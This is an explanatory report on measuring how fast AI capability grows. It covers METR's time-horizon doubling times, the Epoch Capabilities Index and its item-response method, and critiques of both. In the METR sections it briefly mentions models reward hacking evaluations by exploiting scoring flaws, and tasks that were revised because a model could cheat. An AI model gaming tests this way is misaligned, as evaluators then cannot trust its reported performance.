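# Measuring how fast an organisation's own AI capability grows, and comparing it with published trends

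## What does it mean to say that a company's AI is improving faster?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test each new model on large sets of tasks and record how well it does. Plotting those results against time gives a rate of improvement. Independent groups calculate this rate for publicly available models, and a company calculating its own rate can also include models it has trained but not released. In November 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). What "twice as fast" means depends on which test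 is used, which models are counted and how the score is scaled.

### Benchmark scores and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right, so a model that solves 120 of 200 programming problems scores 60%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the relation between a model's ability and its score as an S-curve. At the bottom, models far too weak for the tasks all score 0%, or the score expected from guessing (25% on questions with four options), even if some are weaker than others. In the middle, the score rises in proportion to ability. At the top, a very good model and an even better one both score near 100%.

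Once the best models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. Successive scores of 50%, 90%, 97% and 99% look like progress is stopping, when the benchmark may only have run out of hard questions. In the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) observed that individual benchmarks saturate increasingly quickly, so they can't meaningfully compare models as far apart as OpenAI's GPT-2 and its much later o1. METR still reported difficulty measuring capabilities in its November 2026 update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

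Two measures can keep rising, at least for a while, after any one benchmark has saturated and is no longer useful. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale.

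Analysts then draw the trend through the frontier, the best score any model had reached by a given date. The standard method in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a model only if it scored strictly higher on release than every earlier model. Most releases don't qualify, because companies also sell small models that are cheap and quick to run. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 Nano, which OpenAI released in March 2026, an ECI of 146.3, slightly below the 147.1 of OpenAI's o3 from eleven months earlier. Releasing more small models like Nano would pull down a line through all models, even if the best ones were improving as fast as ever.

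Frontier trends are based on few data points. Epoch AI's trend for the period since September 2024 is based on 13 models. More frequent releases can also be mistaken for faster progress, and Epoch AI checks for this by interpolating daily between one record and the next.

Whether progress sped up, and when, also depends on which company is measured. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings by splitting the public ECI by company. OpenAI's line steepened about twofold in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't steepen until late 2025, by a similar factor. "The frontier sped up" and "Anthropic sped up" are therefore claims about different years and can't be used interchangeably.

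### Released models, internal models and whole systems

Released models are the easiest to track because outsiders can test them too. But they are dated by their release, and the company decides when to release them. If a company starts holding back its strongest model for six months, the capability of its best released model levels off even though research continues at the same pace, then jumps when the company releases the stronger model.

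Internal models, which a company has trained and uses but has not released, avoid that distortion but introduce others. Some are early versions of models that the company also releases. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that two internal models in METR's chart of Anthropic's progress have the same dates as public ones. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the rate METR fitted. dprkay interprets each pair as different stages of the same underlying model. Internal scores may also use a different scale from public ones. Anthropic keeps a private version of the ECI, and one day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it revised the wording to distinguish this version from the public leaderboard.

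People use AI as a whole system, made up of a model, the tools it can use, and a budget of computing power for each task. Kwa and colleagues test "agents", which they define as a model plus a scaffold, the surrounding software through which the model acts. A better scaffold or a bigger budget can raise the score of an unchanged model. Test conditions may also affect how much acceleration a test detects. Epoch AI found a recent speed-up in the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but none in WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restrictive conditions, though with only about a year of older data, the analysis could have missed a real change of pace.

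### Doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. The time horizon has behaved roughly like this: Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The logarithm of such a quantity rises in a straight line, and the slope of that line is the growth rate, g. For a horizon that goes from H₁ at time t₁ to H₂ at time t₂,

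g = (ln H₂ − ln H₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

doubling time = ln 2 / g

If a horizon goes from 2 hours to 12 hours in one year, its logarithm rises by ln 12 − ln 2 = ln 6, or about 1.79, so g is 1.79 per year. The doubling time is ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / 1.79 ≈ 0.387 years, or about 4.6 months.

With real models, the doubling time depends a good deal on which two are compared. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's time horizon estimates as 3 hours for GPT-5, from August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That is two doublings in six months, or a doubling time of three months. GPT-5.2, the previous leader, came out two months before Claude Opus 4.6 and had half its horizon, which gives a doubling time of two months. Analysts fit a line through many models so that the result doesn't depend on just two.

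If every horizon in the series is too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, because the error adds a constant to the logarithm and leaves the slope unchanged. This matters because the horizon lengths depend heavily on how they are measured. Kwa and colleagues found horizons about five times shorter when they required 80% success instead of 50%, with a similar trend. They also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same software issues, so the choice of human baseline can change a horizon substantially. If the size of the error drifts over the years, the doubling time will be wrong too.

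### Three claims that sound alike

"Capability doubled" compares two levels. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, but that alone is no evidence of a speed-up, since a quantity growing at a steady exponential rate keeps doubling. Strictly, it was task length that doubled, not capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the seven-month doubling in task length and concludes that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year", and that by 2030 they would be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. The threefold figure is correct for task length, but the measurement doesn't show that a model with three times the horizon is three times as capable in general, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

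A shorter doubling time means that capability is growing faster than before, but the difference may be modest. If the doubling time falls from seven months to five, progress is 1.4 times as fast.

"Progress is twice as fast" is the stronger claim that the rate itself has doubled. For an exponential quantity, this means that the doubling time has halved. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* converts a seven-month doubling time to growth of about 3.3 times a year. Halving the doubling time to three and a half months squares that yearly factor to nearly 11, rather than doubling it to 6.6.

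In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. The policy gives an example using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a normal year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold in a year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the input need not produce twice the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI might have to make the researchers' labour about ten times as productive to double Anthropic's overall progress, but calls the figure very uncertain.

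A fourth mistake is to measure the speed of improvement by the number of hours gained. In the worked example, the time horizon rose from 2 hours to 12 in the first year, a gain of 10 hours. At the same growth rate, it would rise from 12 hours to 72 in the second year, a gain of 60. Exponential growth always appears to accelerate on a linear scale, so Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before looking for a change in the growth rate.

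### An index that rises in a straight line

The ECI doesn't need a logarithm, because its frontier already rises in a nearly straight line. Epoch AI measures a slope of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The slope for models without that ability was 6 points a year, so the newer line is about 2.3 times as steep.

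These scores have no meaningful doubling time, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take nearly 11 years to double from 150 to 300. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, GPT-5 would score 50, and the frontier would double to 100 in about three and a half years, with the same models, data and slope.

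The size of a point is also a convention. Ho and colleagues, who developed the statistical method behind the index, reported frontier progress of about 0.6 units a year on their own scale. Points per year on one scale therefore can't be compared with points per year on another. The ratio of two slopes on the same scale is safer, because shifting the scale or stretching it evenly leaves the ratio unchanged. For an index, then, "twice as fast" means twice as many points per year.

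Even so, the ratio depends on the measure. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. A company's AI may be improving twice as fast as before on one measure, but have sped up much less on another.

### Calendar time and computing power

All of these trends relate performance to calendar time, whereas a scaling law relates performance to the computing power used to train a model. The two are easy to confuse because computing power has grown so steadily. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate by Amodei and Hernandez that the computing power used in AI training doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. A company could follow an unchanging scaling law for years and still show a rising trend, simply because it kept buying more chips.

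Better software also contributes to the trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that each year developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability. A trend over time combines the effects of compute and software, and they can't be separated without further data. In Anthropic's example, a company reaches the 81-fold year if its compute grows 27-fold and its algorithms still improve threefold, or if compute grows threefold and the algorithms improve 27-fold. Both would appear on the chart as progress at twice the old speed, although the first results from spending a great deal of money and the second from a change in the company's research.

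### Who uses internal rates

Companies use these rates to judge their own position. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the rate is one of the triggers for its heaviest safety measures, if AI plausibly caused much of the increase. According to Cotra, the company said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Forecasters also use the rates. Cotra's essay extrapolates from METR's result to superintelligence within a year, but presents this as the naive reading.

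Outside evaluators want to measure progress inside a company partly because models exist there before anyone else can test them, so a speed-up should appear there first. Ho and colleagues could detect a twofold acceleration from public scores within two to three months of its start, but they showed this in simulated data. Evaluators also want to check what companies report about themselves, which Chan and Huamani note has been the main source of information about the technology and its risks. METR's check took about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and interviews with staff. Readers can only partly follow that check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

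## How is the doubling time of the time horizon calculated, and how short is it now?

METR's doubling time comes from two calculations. The first turns each model's successes and failures on a set of tasks into a single number, its time horizon. The second fits a line through those horizons, plotted against release date. Critics have objected to both.

### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's original paper, used 170 of them. The 66 shortest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one of these, the person picks the shell script out of four file names. Most of the others take from a minute to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

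METR then timed skilled people doing the tasks. It recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and recorded more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. This excludes many attempts, because people succeeded in only 286 of 558, leaving aside the very short tasks. For 21 tasks METR had no timings and used its researchers' estimates.

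Each model attempts the same tasks several times, about eight in the original study and six now. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Staff also check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. One evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's web page of running estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

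METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If a model has horizon h, its chance p of succeeding at a task of length t is

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

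The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

h₈₀ = h · e^(−ln 4 / β)

Kwa and colleagues found a roughly fivefold gap between the two horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

By the same arithmetic, when a model's horizon doubles, its success rate on tasks it used to solve half the time rises to about 64%. Raising that rate from 50% to 80% takes 2.3 doublings.

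A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

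### From horizons to a doubling time

The second calculation is an ordinary linear regression. With d as a model's release date, METR fits

ln h = a + b · d

doubling time = ln 2 / b

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which meant redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random 10,000 times and repeating the analysis on each draw. The doubling time for the 80% horizon was nearly the same, at 204 days.

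This interval allows for luck in the choice of tasks, but treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

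ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias because METR hasn't published the necessary data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. This would understate recent models' horizons more than older models', so the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

Something similar may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with estimated human times. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the time estimates, which assume a programmer who already knows the project, may be too low, especially for the easier problems. That would make older models look weaker than they were and the trend look steeper.

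### How the estimate has changed

METR has published three main sets of estimates. A doubling time of T days corresponds to growth of 2^(365/T) times a year.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, original tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times |
| January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
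| January 2026, original tasks | 2023 to 2025 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026, harder tasks | up to late 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first estimate, published in March 2025, was a doubling time of seven months, which other authors still quote. OpenAI's o3, released the following month, was well above that trend line, which suggested that recent growth was faster. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Kwa and colleagues found a much shorter doubling time for 2024's models, 143 days, but a single year has too few frontier models to determine the trend precisely.

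In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

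The calculated doubling time fell because the tasks changed, not because AI had sped up between the two calculations. The new tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. On the original tasks, the first GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5, released 877 days later, had a horizon of 138 minutes. That is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On the new tasks, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days.

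METR also switched testing software and re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, but it attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the tasks, along with random noise. It describes progress as "20% more rapid" under the new version. More exactly, the doubling time is 21% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher.

A revision of the tasks produced an apparent acceleration of about a quarter, so two doubling times can show that a company has sped up only if they come from the same tasks. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2023 also shortens the doubling time, from 131 days to 89. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure.

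In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues used a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that the length of task frontier models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is shorter than January's estimate of 131 days but within its interval of 107 to 161 days, and the tasks had changed again. The two figures are compatible with a steady rate since 2023.

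In news coverage of the update, Faisal writes that METR's original chart showed a doubling roughly every four months, but the original paper's figure was seven months. Four months matches the trend since 2023 under Time Horizon 1.1.

Later models give a better test of which rate was right. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January tasks. After a year, that would grow to about 19 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 37 hours if every 131 days, and 53 hours if every 3.6 months. Faisal says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon grew 7.5-fold in at most a year, so it doubled about every four months or faster. The 196-day rate was therefore too slow for 2026, but we can't tell from this comparison which of the two faster rates is right.

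### How uncertain the latest horizons are

METR's time horizon estimates become less precise as models improve. On the January tasks, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.8 to 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimate of 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, which is about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

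The upper end is so high because the suite has few tasks that the model fails. Of 19 tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Such results show that the horizon is long but put only a weak upper limit on it. The lengths of these tasks are also less certain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

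In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. It did not update the chart again until November. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. So for about six months, anyone comparing a company's internal progress with METR's public trend had to extrapolate the trend.

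A mistake in the analysis also affected the published horizons until METR corrected it in March 2026. The mistake was in regularization, a penalty that statisticians add to a fit to keep its parameters from taking extreme values.

Adding longer tasks lets the scale measure longer horizons, but Cotra doubts that this can go on indefinitely. A month-long project is easier to divide among several people than an hour-long bug fix, and a team would often finish it sooner than one person. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a model could do them separately. If most long projects are partly bundles of shorter ones, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to do much longer ones too, and its horizon would stop being a useful number. Cotra thinks that dividing projects this way "probably won't fully work", because people working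 on a long project benefit from understanding all of it. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR scored all of its original tasks automatically, which leaves out much of what researchers do. To check whether this mattered, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both, with no plateau on the messier tasks. Even the messiest of these tasks had a result that a computer could check, so the comparison is weak evidence about work that only a person can assess.

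The November 2026 update included some work of that kind. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

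Training methods may explain the gap. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a computer can check each answer immediately, but is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to take, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was no surprise, and he welcomed the shift to more creative evaluations.

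These results measure the level of ability and give little information about its growth. If every model scores zero, there is no slope to measure, and scores on a benchmark can stay at zero for years while models improve. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers. How it carries over to a company's everyday research is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter.

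### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

On METR's chart, an increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, allowing difficulty to rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They found that the first increase is much easier than the second.

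Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together from the scores. In their main version, each task has its own difficulty, θ, and each model its own ability, α. The log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal α − βθ, where β scales the effect of difficulty. Average difficulty is a function f of the logarithm of the time a human takes. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. They found that f is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so for these models a typical 20-minute task was hardly more difficult than a typical 4-minute one.

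On data left out of the fit, both new methods predicted success better than a version of METR's method on all twelve measures. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the old method cut straight across the flat stretch. Some of the corrected horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

In the flat stretch, a small gain in ability adds a lot to a model's horizon, so progress there could look faster than it was. Frontier models passed through that stretch between 2023 and early 2025, part of the period covered by the 131-day estimate. If the flat stretch had caused the fast trend, growth should have slowed once models left it. Under Time Horizon 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling about every 113 days, on a part of the scale where each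 doubling requires a larger gain in ability. The exact rate is uncertain because it comes from only two models with wide intervals, but there is no sign of the slowdown.

### Is growth levelling off?

An exponential and an S-curve look alike until the S-curve begins to flatten. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a levelling-off curve at least as well. They took 15 frontier models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and fitted

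h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling that the horizon would eventually approach. The estimated inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025, eight months in the past. The mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

METR generally responds to such proposals by saying that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. Also, when only the early part of an S-curve is available, small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

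The comparison of errors is also weaker than it looks. Ge and colleagues measured error in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, the early models barely affect the fit. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds, so a curve could overestimate it sixtyfold and be wrong by only 2 minutes. A miss of 71 minutes on one recent model could produce the exponential's entire error of 340. The S-curve was therefore fitted mainly to the last few models, and it has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable.

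Later models are a fairer test of the simple S-curve, and they show that it was wrong about the plateau. An S-curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. The models released closest to that date had horizons of about 100 minutes on the original tasks, which implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The change of tasks explains some of the difference, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage would only bring it to about six hours. The low end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, could still fit under that ceiling, but a horizon of a work week can't.

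Ge and colleagues say they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. Their second model is harder to rule out. It treats an AI model's time horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training in step-by-step reasoning that began with OpenAI's o1, each with its own S-curve. In this model, the base-model curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. On this view, growth looked exponential because gains from reasoning took over as gains from base models flattened out, and continued exponential growth would require new breakthroughs.

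The reports from November 2026 show no slowdown, but they come only five months after the second inflection point. Even if growth continues for years, a supporter of the theory could attribute it to another breakthrough. The simplified version for which Ge and colleagues prove their theorem, a plain product of S-curves, is easier to check. Each S-curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start, so the product's must fall too, and doubling times should get longer, but METR's have become shorter. The full version can still fit shorter doubling times, because it lets reasoning start small and add to an existing base.

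### Is the exponential built into the method?

METR fits models' success against the logarithm of the time tasks take humans, then plots the logarithm of the horizon. A reader could reasonably suspect that these choices produce a straight line on the final chart regardless of how the models perform.

The formula for p shows what the logistic assumption contributes. It can be rewritten as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (ln h − ln t)

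If β is the same for all models and h doubles every T days, the log-odds of success on a task of any fixed length rise by β · ln 2 every T days. Under METR's assumptions, exponential growth in the horizon is therefore equivalent to a linear rise in the log-odds over time. The assumptions don't guarantee either trend. If models had stopped improving in 2024, their log-odds would have stopped rising and the fitted horizons would have levelled off.

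Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. METR uses the dates only when it plots the results, so the exponential growth is "entirely empirical". In its original paper, METR also tried fitting a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date, and both fitted the data much worse than an exponential.

A narrower version of the objection is stronger, namely that the straight line may be a trend in ability, which METR's method expresses in hours. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability (α) to fit METR's chart and found them almost identical to METR's horizons. Their own corrected horizons matched METR's less closely. On this evidence the steady trend is real, but it is exponential growth in task length only if difficulty keeps rising in step with the logarithm of the time humans take.

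That relation held roughly for tasks of up to 30 hours, apart from the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow it. Even if the pace of research doesn't change, horizons will rise sharply if difficulty increases more slowly among tasks that take weeks, and will appear to stall if it increases faster. The November 2026 suite extends the scale towards such tasks, so a later change in the doubling time could come from the models or from the tasks.

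## How does a capability index combine many benchmarks, and how fast has it risen?

METR's estimate of the doubling time can change whenever METR replaces its tasks, but a capability index depends less on any one set of tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines older and newer benchmarks because, according to Epoch AI, a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years. The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with scores for 264 models.

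### Ability, difficulty and steepness

Item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, is also the method behind the index. It comes from educational testing, where a pupil who gets 70% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 90% on an easy exam. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013) credit much of its early development to Lord and Rasch, who published in 1953 and 1961. In Rasch's model, the chance p that a person of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty d depends only on the difference between the two, through the same logistic function σ that METR uses:

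p = σ(θ − d)

Epoch AI applies this to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and adds a number for how sharply each benchmark separates models. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The steepness α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

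Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can differ in how quickly scores rise with ECI. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, the machine-learning benchmark, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their steepness is 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. The steeper benchmark separates similar models better, but only over a narrow range of ECI.

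METR's time horizon formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the time people take in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

### Two models and three benchmarks

To get from a score s to a capability, we can turn the formula around:

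C_m − D_b = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α_b

Suppose an older and a newer model have taken these tests, and each benchmark has a steepness of 0.1:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 88% | 50% | not tested |
| Newer model | not tested | 73% | 27% |

If the older model's capability is set at 130, its 50% score on Medium means that Medium's difficulty is also 130. Its 88% score on Easy puts its capability 20 points above Easy's difficulty, because ln(0.88 / 0.12) is about 2 and 2 / 0.1 is 20, so Easy's difficulty is 110. The newer model scores 73% on Medium, which puts its capability 10 points above Medium's difficulty, at 140. It scores 27% on Hard, which puts Hard's difficulty 10 points above the model's capability, at 150. The formula can also estimate the missing scores, which are about 12% for the older model on Hard and about 95% for the newer one on Easy.

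A third model tested only on Hard that scored 50% would get 150, even though it shares no benchmark with the older model. Epoch AI can compare models from different years through chains like this one, but an error in any link carries over to everything beyond it. The 10-point gap between the older and newer models is calculated from Medium alone. If Medium's steepness were 0.2, the gap would be 5 points. Two models aren't enough to estimate steepness, so Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks at once.

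With more data, the scores start to imply different capabilities for the same model. If the newer model took Easy and scored 90% instead of 95%, that result alone would put it at 132, not 140. The fit has to settle on a value between the estimates, and it should give less weight to Easy, where small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. At a steepness of 0.1, one percentage point corresponds to about 0.4 ECI points around a score of 50%, but about 2 points around 95%.

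The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% on its hardest tier would put a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the index, while 95% would put it at 176 ± 4, making the second estimate more than five times as uncertain. This calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level. Epoch AI's current method assumes less noise near 0% and 100%, which would make the second estimate about 2.3 times as uncertain as the first.

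### Which scores go in

Epoch AI rescales some scores before fitting. A score no better than guessing becomes zero, so on a test with four options per question, a raw 70% becomes 60%. Epoch AI also adjusts for faulty questions, which lower the highest possible score. It found an error rate of 43% in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers, so the highest possible score is 57% and a raw 40% becomes about 70%. If a model has several results on a benchmark, from different settings or providers, Epoch AI uses only the highest.

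The results come from Epoch AI's own tests, outside leaderboards and developers, who may choose to report flattering ones. Epoch AI says its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because those results appear whether they are good or bad. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Epoch AI still lists ensuring that scores from different testers are comparable as future work.

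The ECI's 59 benchmarks include METR's time horizons, so agreement between the two measures is not fully independent, though METR's series is a small part of the index.

### How two models fix the units

The zero and the size of a point are conventions because the formula's predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by 100, or if they all double and every steepness halves. The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, settle both. If c is a model's capability on the raw scale that comes out of the fit,

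ECI = 130 + 20 · (c − c_Sonnet) / (c_GPT-5 − c_Sonnet)

The two anchors' scores are fixed by definition and have no margin of error, so any error in measuring those models affects other models' scores. Suppose new data put GPT-5 only 18 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the old scale, and changed nothing else. Epoch AI would still set GPT-5 at 150, which would stretch the whole scale. A model at 170 would move to about 174, and the trend in points per year would rise by 11%.

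### The change to a Bayesian model

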